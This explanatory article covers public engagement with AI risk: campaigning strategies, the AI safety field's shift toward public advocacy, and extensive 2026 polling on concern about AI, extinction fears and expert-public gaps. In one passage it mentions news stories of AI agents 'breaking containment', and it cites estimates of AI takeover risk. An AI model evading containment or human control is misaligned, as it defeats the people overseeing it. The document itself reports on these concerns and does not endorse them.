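# How public engagement with AI risk is built, and the part that leaders and narratives play

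## What does building public engagement with AI risk mean?

Building public engagement with AI risk means involving ordinary citizens in decisions about the dangers of artificial intelligence, so that what they want influences governments and companies. AI risk covers any serious harm from AI, ranging from a scam call in a cloned voice to human extinction. Huck's magazine long read *The people fighting back against an AI future* covers scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren who do this work.

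Building public engagement with AI risk means narrowing the mobilisation gap, which is the difference between the share of people who are concerned about AI and the share who take any action. Polls in the United States and many other countries find that majorities are uneasy about AI, but few of those people have joined a group, gone to a meeting or voted differently because of it.

### Three kinds of worry

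Present harms are those people already experience: fraud, faked images, surveillance, lost jobs, companies training models on artists' work without asking, and data centres straining local water and power. Misuse means someone deliberately uses a capable AI system to do damage they could not have done alone, such as shutting down a hospital's network or designing a pathogen. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system, even if nobody intended harm. Its worst outcome would be human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, a danger usually called existential risk.

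These worries have different causes and so need different remedies. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, doesn't help a translator who is out of work. Alarm about one danger also doesn't automatically spread to the others. A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, writes in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, alerted people to the danger of cyberattacks but not yet to the dangers of biological weapons or loss of control.

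Campaigners disagree about which worry to lead with. In September 2026 protesters went to Downing Street citing an Anthropic researcher's warning of a greater than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade, which IBTimes UK used in its headline, *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Pull The Plug, a British grassroots group, called a London street protest for 5 December over misinformation, surveillance, data centres and the theft of copyrighted work.

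The case for starting with present harms is mostly that people can see them. People can object to a data centre near their home without accepting a forecast about AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that climate campaigners made a global problem tangible in a similar way, by tying it to things like traffic pollution. Those who would rather lead with extinction worry that a movement formed around water use could win everything it asks for without reducing the risk of losing control of AI, which may be the biggest danger. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor grasp of the situation would overwhelm any alliance between the two camps, and gave data centre water use as an example of where they can't agree on the facts. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development,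 takes a middle course, welcoming people with any worry about AI provided they back its proposed solutions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a factual question, which is whether people who join over water use will stay to campaign about loss of control.

### From awareness to membership

Several steps lie between first hearing of a danger and belonging to a group that does something about it. An invented person, Ruth, will illustrate each step. She does the billing at a dental practice in Ohio and has a fifteen-year-old son.

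Ruth reaches awareness when her brother-in-law sends her a clip of a scientist saying that AI could escape human control. She now knows that some people think this, but has no view of her own. She becomes concerned in March, when a caller with her son's voice asks her to wire bail money. A pollster who rang the next day would record her as very concerned. That would be accurate, but it would predict almost nothing about what she does next, because the rent, her mother's hip and her son's maths grade all matter more to her than AI. This ranking reflects salience, which is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues, as distinct from what the person thinks about it. AI becomes much more salient to Ruth when the practice where she works buys software that does most of the billing and cuts her to three days a week.

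To take action, Ruth also needs somebody to ask her. A hygienist at work offers her a lift to a rally on Tuesday, where Ruth signs a petition and phones her representative. Many people stop there, but two days later the woman who runs the local group calls Ruth to ask what she thought of it and whether she could look after the sign-in table next month. Ruth's involvement has become sustained membership by autumn, when she keeps the group's accounts and has brought in two new people.

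A campaign can do very well at one step and fail at the next. For example, a documentary with ten million viewers may raise a lot of awareness but recruit no members. The steps can also happen in a different order. Ruth might have taken the seat in the car because she liked the hygienist, and started to worry on the way home. Salience matters especially because officials respond to it. According to *The invisible side of AI governance*, public concern is the main reason that child safety comes at the top of AI policy in several countries, although experts had not ranked it first.

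### The inside game and the outside game

The inside game is influence through direct access to officials and companies, while the outside game works through public pressure from protests, the press, petitions or votes.

Work with policymakers can go largely unseen by the public, as CeSIA's part in the Hiroshima AI Process shows. The G7 countries started the process, and the secretariat of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, oversees its reporting framework, which is essentially a list of questions that AI companies answer in public. CeSIA worked on the questions and got in one about thresholds for unacceptable risk and some about whistleblower protection. In a post, its co-founder estimates that about 70 per cent of CeSIA's work is invisible in this way, consisting of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. The post also describes a mistake newcomers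 make, called "the bazooka", in which they arrive with prepared talking points and use them all in one meeting. That may do no harm in a parliament with hundreds of members, but in a government's executive branch only three or four people may matter, and they all know one another. The author prefers to help an adviser with whatever they are working on that month, then wait for them to call back with a question closer to the real concern. The post concedes that this method has a weakness, since the adviser may be gone after the next election.

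One example of the outside game is the rallies that Irreplaceable held across 50 cities and college campuses on 20 October 2026 to demand legislation from Congress and a freeze on AI development. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched the American nonprofit that August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that about two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. They had no appointment, but wanted the company and their elected representatives to see them.

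Some work falls between the inside and outside games. ControlAI, a campaign group, briefs British members of parliament one by one while building public pressure, so that ministers feel pressure from both parliament and the public. The two games probably differ most in language. An outsider can say "extinction" and mean it, while an insider tends to look for a sentence that an official could safely repeat.

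### Mobilising and organising

A group that plays the outside game needs people, and it can mobilise or organise them. Mobilising means getting people who already agree with the group to act. Organising means developing people into members who lead others. In Ruth's case, the offer of a seat in the car was mobilising and the phone call two days later was organising.

For a 2014 book, the political scientist Hahrie Han compared pairs of local chapters from two national organisations, one in health and one in environmental politics. Both chapters in a pair worked on the same issue in the same kind of community, but one was better at getting people involved. According to Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, the high-engagement chapters practised both mobilising and organising. Because the pairs were so well matched, the community or the issue is unlikely to explain the difference,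 but a study of two organisations can't establish how far the finding applies to an issue as new as AI.

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for the October protest, is almost entirely mobilising. It is aimed at people who already want a freeze, who can use it to sign a demand, find the nearest walkout or host a new one. Han's example of the two methods together is Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign. She told Good Authority, a politics site, that 30,000 volunteers had led 10,000 neighbourhood teams, which brought 2.2 million volunteers into the campaign. The data operation got most of the press, but Han gives much of the credit to the slow recruiting and training of those team leaders.

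Han calls groups that do neither "lone wolves." They seek power through the information they present in legal briefs, public comments and research. For a long time, that fairly described the AI safety field.

### Why the AI safety field avoided the public

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, funders and policy staff who try to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Many of them came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. They took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks, where a few experts could hope to influence decisions without persuading the public.

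Going public about AI risk seemed likely to do harm. One fear was that publicity would start a race. To explain why a machine might overpower humanity, a campaigner has to explain how powerful it would be, and a minister or a general might take in only that part. On the field's own forums, people debated whether it was wise even to write openly about an AI arms race. Others replied that awareness among leaders might just as well lead to cooperation, but neither side had much evidence.

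*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists reasons people in the field gave for not trying to slow AI down. They feared that pressure would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, and let reckless ones take the lead. They also worried that it would damage friendships with AI developers, which the field valued as a way to get safety taken seriously inside their companies. And persuading the public seemed absurdly ambitious to them when even AI professors were so hard to convince.

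Grace found this modesty odd in people who had been willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine. Grace pointed out that societies have held back many valuable technologies out of caution, including human cloning and nuclear energy. Even so, Grace's answer on whether to try to slow AI was only a strong "probably". Freitas-Groff (2017) had already dissented in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*. Freitas-Groff doubted that winning over the public would backfire and expected polarisation only from confrontational outreach, but allowed that talking about superintelligence directly might not help.

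### What changed its mind

OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay appeared. Over the following year, policymakers began to discuss extinction risk seriously, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest research groups in the field, changed its strategy. Bourgon (2024), its new chief executive, explained why in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI thought alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction, but the shift in opinion after ChatGPT had made government action look more possible. A few months later, the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed "broad public communication and policy change" as MIRI's new top priority.

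Transformer lists President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act among the inside game's gains. The Trump administration has since rescinded the order, and the EU has moved to delay and weaken its act. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a fairly mild safety bill for the largest models, after leading AI companies fought it. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a network of political spending committees, launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry and oppose the rest, and good relations with a few officials offer little protection against that much money.

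Some writers in the field now say that the main shortage is of political will rather than technical research. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) argues that companies under competitive pressure don't adopt even basic safety practices, so somebody has to enforce them. The post cites tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world tries roughly as hard as it does today, and at about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and they don't address whether public pressure could bring about such an agreement.

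CeSIA's co-founder has only partly come round to public engagement, and still thinks a well-briefed cabinet adviser is worth a lot more than a well-briefed member of parliament, at least in France. The co-founder also suspects that campaigners who aim for a moratorium neglect more modest requests that might pass, such as mandatory incident reporting. But the author retracted a claim in an early draft of *The invisible side of AI governance* that the general public has no power, partly because of the American midterm campaign, in which local anger at data centres could undo the insider work of a $200 million political committee.

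### A dated outline

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- May 2023: Joep Meindertsma founds PauseAI in Utrecht, and the group holds its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, as Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) recounts.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk with signatures from leading researchers and heads of AI companies.
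- May 2024: PauseAI coordinates protests in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul, by the account in PauseAI's *About Us*.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case against building superintelligence to general readers.
- August 2026: Irreplaceable launches in the United States.
- September 2026: Protesters take a warning of human extinction to Downing Street.
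- 20 October 2026: Irreplaceable holds its national walkout for a freeze on AI.
- 1 November 2026: PauseAI's German branch, by now with 15 local groups, rallies at the Brandenburg Gate for an international agreement, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026).
- 21 November 2026: PauseAI rallies in London for a moratorium on advanced AI, as reported by Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.
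- 5 December 2026: Pull The Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion lead the March Against The Machines through central London.

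## What do people think about AI risk, and how much does it matter to them?

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, and this holds in good surveys that ask about it in quite different ways. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from that year for the research site Our World in Data and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Each used a probability sample, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of letting them sign up. Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. In one that Roser cites, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, put the same question to a random sample, 3 per cent agreed.

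### What a middle answer does

In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. A campaigner could accurately say that 89 per cent of Americans are at least as concerned as excited, and a lobbyist that 46 per cent are at least as excited as concerned, because both figures include the 37 per cent who felt both equally.

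In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post whether AI was good or bad for society, with no middle answer. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57 per cent said bad and 42 per cent said good. The negative share is close to Pew's, but the positive share is more than four times as large. Most people who choose a middle answer on AI would probably favour it if they had to choose, though the comparison is imperfect because somebody can think AI is good for society and still worry about it. Nearly all the strong opinions were negative, with 17 per cent calling AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent extremely good.

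Roser's title slightly overstates the case, because answers do lean positive when the question is about AI in science and technology. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of respondents agreed that using AI in these fields would make life better for the average person, and 35 per cent that it would make life worse. People seem to think better of AI in this setting, but 70 per cent of respondents still expected harmful unintended outcomes, against 52 per cent who expected valuable ones.

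### Too fast, but how much slower?

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers a February poll that asked nearly the same question but let people say they weren't sure. In that poll, 63 per cent said too quickly, 19 per cent the right pace and 2 per cent too slowly, while 16 per cent were unsure. Adding the "unsure" option seems to have reduced the share choosing every answer except "too quickly", which makes that one of the more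 reliable findings in this field.

People's views on how fast AI should develop depend much more on the options they are given. Quinnipiac University's national telephone poll offered four in September. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In the same month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligent AI and halt advanced development until a new federal regulator had set rules. More than two-thirds agreed with the bill, according to the news site Common Dreams.

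Those two policies are fairly similar, but support for the second was more than twice as high, most likely because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown and Data for Progress's couldn't. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, is consistent with this explanation. Its poll made voters choose between pairs of policies, and they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 per cent to 21. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Groups such as PauseAI and Irreplaceable, which ask for a halt, can truthfully cite a majority, though a good part of that majority would accept a weaker policy. Quinnipiac found the broadest agreement on milder measures, with 86 per cent in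 favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

Opinion on data centres varies just as much. In the ABC News poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new ones nationally, and even more opposed them in their own community. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, with a neutral option, and found 49 per cent against construction in their area, 21 per cent in favour and 30 per cent neutral. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll with the opposite result, 37 per cent in favour of a local data centre and 28 per cent against. But support fell to 23 per cent when the question included a $5 monthly increase in the person's energy bill, and to 12 per cent when the increase was $50. Many people apparently have no firm view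 of a data centre until they think about what it would cost them.

### How many people fear extinction?

Polls put the share of Americans who fear human extinction from AI anywhere from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is the highest recent figure. Politico's September poll is next, at 63 per cent (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) explains that these respondents saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports a poll that asked about technology in general. The lowest figure, about a quarter, comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument. Its director of political data discusses the results in *NEW POLL* (Jain,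 2026).

| Poll, 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September, in Common Dreams | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, March | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, in ABC News | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
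| The Argument, May–June, in Jain | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

One person could give all these answers without contradiction. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may well be concerned about it and call the risk moderate, but wouldn't call it likely. Quinnipiac's wording is especially easy to agree with, because "could potentially threaten" covers even a small chance. Roughly three-quarters of Americans won't dismiss the idea, and between a quarter and a third think it a serious prospect. Campaigners usually quote the larger number, but the smaller one is a better guide to how many people broadly share the view of the researchers who raise the alarm.

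Extinction still comes last when people compare it with other dangers. A 2025 report by the Seismic Foundation placed existential risk at the bottom of the public's worries about AI, and the 2026 polls support that finding. Of the five dangers ABC's respondents rated, extinction was the least likely to be seen as a high risk, at 33 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs, 62 per cent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54 per cent for greater inequality. In the YouGov survey, 41 per cent worried that technology would end the human race, while 84 per cent worried about misinformation and 83 per cent about personal privacy. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two dangers, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on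 their own.

People can rank extinction last among AI's dangers and still care about it. Respondents were mostly rating how likely or worrying each danger is, and it would be odd if they thought extinction likelier than hacking. A third of the country is also a lot of people. In the ABC poll, about as many Americans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction as saw a big chance of it making everyday tasks easier.

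### What has changed since 2023

Pew has asked every year since 2021 whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. It has barely changed since, at 51, 50 and 52 per cent over the next three years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Other pollsters found small shifts in both directions. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried in December 2025, up seven points in two years, whereas Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026.

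Specific worries about AI have grown more than general concern. Pew found that 71 per cent of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that 53 per cent are extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. People are also getting angrier. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30 per cent described themselves as angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19 per cent in late 2024.

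By the autumn of 2026 Americans had been hearing for months, often from people inside AI companies, that the technology could end all life on Earth. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) also mentions constant stories about groups of AI agents "breaking containment". Yet polls show little sign of a jump in concern. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September the figure was 53 per cent, and 34 per cent expected more good both times. The share who think AI is moving too fast was 63 per cent in Pew's February survey and 64 per cent in AP-NORC's in late September.

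In contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid rise in concern, based on a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. This evidence is somewhat weaker because YouGov uses an opt-in panel. But Quinnipiac's question has a weakness too, since someone newly frightened of rogue AI agents might not expect them to affect day-to-day life. YouGov's 41 per cent on extinction in March and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent in September can't show how far opinion has changed, because the questions are far too different. On the whole, the incidents seem to have given people who already disliked AI another reason to, while persuading few others to dislike it.

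### Who worries most

Pew's national figure has stayed flat, but young adults have become much more concerned. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 39 per cent in 2024, then to 47 per cent, and to 55 per cent in 2026. The share who were mainly excited fell from 25 to 11 per cent over the same five years. Concern among people aged 50 to 64, by contrast, dropped from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent. In the environmental survey, the share of adults under 30 who were extremely or very concerned rose from 38 to 60 per cent in a single year, overtaking every other age group.

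Early in 2026, a Fox News poll found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace than those aged 60 or over. Older polls are therefore a poor guide to which generation to recruit from. The Fox News poll also found that women were more likely than men to say AI was moving too fast. Pollsters publish less about sex than about age or party, so it's hard to tell how large or lasting that difference is.

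Party differences have changed even more. Republicans were the more concerned party when Pew began asking in 2021. By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later, the Pew figures given by Roser were 49 and 56 per cent. The party gap on whether AI is advancing too quickly may also have widened during 2026. Around the end of May, 66 per cent of Republicans and 71 per cent of Democrats told YouGov (2026) that it was. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 54 and 76 per cent. In the Economist/YouGov poll of the same month, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

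President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September, and some Republicans may have followed his lead, while some Democrats may have reacted against a president they dislike. The polls can't separate these explanations, and some of the apparent change comes from comparing pollsters who asked different questions. AI is still much less partisan than climate change. More than half of Republicans think it is moving too fast, and AP-NORC found similar shares of both parties saying that the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. Democrats are now the more worried party, but Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found them more doubtful than Republicans that the US government can regulate AI effectively, which complicates campaigning for regulation.

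Americans are more negative about AI than people in most other countries. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and most people felt good about AI and expected it to improve their country. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones in only three places: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", because people who use AI more generally worry less, yet many people in these rich countries use it every day. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that nobody knows whether regular use calms people or calm people are readier to use AI. Even among daily users in the United States, 48 per cent told Rutgers that they were worried.

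People can feel good about AI in general and still expect it to eliminate jobs. A separate Pew survey, also of 37 countries, found a mix of concern and excitement about AI alongside pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). A campaign about work might therefore find an audience in countries where few people would listen to a campaign against AI itself.

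### Worried, but about other things more

Measuring how much AI matters to people takes different questions from measuring what they think about it. Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words and publishes the answers as *Most Important Problem*. Pew Research Center (2026) also used an open question, asking registered voters which one issue they would most like congressional candidates to talk about, and lists every answer that reached 4 per cent. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) and Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) instead gave voters a list that included AI. Navigator surveyed 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts, and Echelon surveyed voters nationally.

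| Poll, 2026 | Question | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–October | Most important problem (open) | 1% or less each month, for all computers and technology | Government, 26% in October |
| Navigator Research, 5–14 May | Top priority for Congress | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June, in Jain | Top two issues | 6% | |
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest or second biggest issue | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
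| Pew Research Center, 6–12 July | Issue candidates should talk about (open) | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |

These figures probably understate how much AI matters to people. Somebody who fears losing a job to AI may answer "jobs", and somebody angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices may answer "cost of living". But AI would still be far down the list even after a generous adjustment for such answers. Gallup's monthly figure stayed at 1 per cent or below throughout the alarms of September and October. AI is unlikely to rank much higher in other countries. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) asked people in 107 countries about their nation's most pressing problem, and the main answers were the economy, work, governance and safety.

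In The Argument's poll, voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction are hardly more likely than other voters to rank it among their top two issues. Of every 1,000 voters, about 270 think extinction from AI is likely, about 60 put AI in their top two issues, and only about 20 do both. So roughly 7 per cent of the voters who expect extinction treat AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. Because these figures are rounded, the true difference could be a little larger or zero.

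Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion. Polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Yank-Jacobs worries that the equivalent for AI would be a crisis. Another explanation is that people don't believe they can do anything, which more alarming information wouldn't do much to change. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take over the interstate, brought up the film *Terminator* when the Associated Press asked about AI, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

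Low salience also explains how voters can have a clear preference on AI but rarely base their vote on it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 per cent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. Ruth, the invented billing clerk, could be one of them and still vote for whichever candidate seemed more likely to lower her rent.

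A small minority can still matter in a close election. In a House district where 300,000 people vote, 1 per cent is 3,000 people, and if they all switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points. For AI to cause such a switch, the candidates must visibly differ on it and voters must trust one of them to act. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent of adults said the Democrats, 21 per cent said the Republicans and 39 per cent trusted neither. Quinnipiac found a clearer Democratic lead among registered voters that same week, 42 per cent to 29, but respondents who saw no difference between the parties had to volunteer that answer.

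## How far apart are experts and the public?

AI experts are far more optimistic than the public about what AI will do for people, but both groups worry about many of the same harms and doubt that governments will regulate it well. The clearest comparison comes from two surveys that Pew Research Center ran in 2024, reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew asked the same questions of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts drawn from the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences.

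| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |
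| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public are 39 points apart on whether AI will be good for the country, but only about 4 points apart on regulation and on trust in companies. A campaigner can truthfully say that most experts fear weak regulation, but not that most expect AI to make the country worse. Experts are less likely than the public to expect job losses overall, but nearly twice as likely to expect them among truck drivers.

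British evidence is similar. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, carried out in the summer of 2024, that reused some questions from a 2023 poll of the UK public. Among the researchers, 9 per cent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers said AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. Yet both groups picked the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, although those based in Britain gave much the same answers as the rest.

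Pew Research Center surveyed the public again in February and June 2026 but didn't survey a matching group of experts either time. The closest follow-up is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the April and May round of a regular survey. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). About 58 per cent of the experts, 70 per cent of the superforecasters and 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years.

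The expert figure is almost the same as Pew Research Center's, but the public figure is more than twice as high. Public opinion probably hasn't improved that much, since Pew found that 11 per cent of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in August 2024 and 9 per cent in June 2026. The difference more likely comes from who was in each sample and how the question was worded. Experts are more optimistic in both studies, but the gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 39 points.

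### Experts expect faster progress

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they expect slower progress than experts do. The panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

All three groups' forecasts were probably too low. They also forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of 2026, at the same success rate. The median answer was three hours among the public and 3.4 hours among experts. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached three hours and six minutes.

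The gap in expectations also seems to be growing. The panel rates AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. If people adopted all the experts' beliefs, they would expect AI to change the world sooner and feel better about it.

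### What the 5 per cent figure means

The two groups are harder to compare on the chance of catastrophe, because pollsters usually ask the public how worried they are but ask researchers for a probability. A widely quoted figure for researchers is 5 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the source, and it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The paper appeared in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023, before most of the progress that now worries people. Its lead author, Katja Grace, also wrote the 2022 essay on slowing down AI.

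Each researcher saw one of three versions of the question. The first asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. The second asked for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The third limited the first to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5 per cent.

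These medians can't all be right. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the answers clearly depended on what the question brought to mind. Wording had an even larger effect on the same survey's estimates of timing. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but the equivalent date for every occupation was 2116.

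The median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their mean answer to the first version as 16.2 per cent. Its own respondents, the audience at a Harvard event, put the risk near 50 per cent. The researchers' mean is far above their median because some of them gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers say 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. Their median is 5 and their mean is about 16, much like the real figures, but two of them see no danger and one thinks disaster very likely. In the actual survey, between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the version, put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

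Many individual researchers also had mixed expectations. Sixty-eight per cent thought machines that outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Only 15 per cent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so critics have asked whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends it in an *FAQ* that gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation didn't mention risk, participants received $50, and researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5 per cent. That last finding makes bias less likely, but it also means that many of the experts behind the figure had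 hardly considered the subject. AI Impacts accepts that it isn't clear how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction. It repeated the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon".

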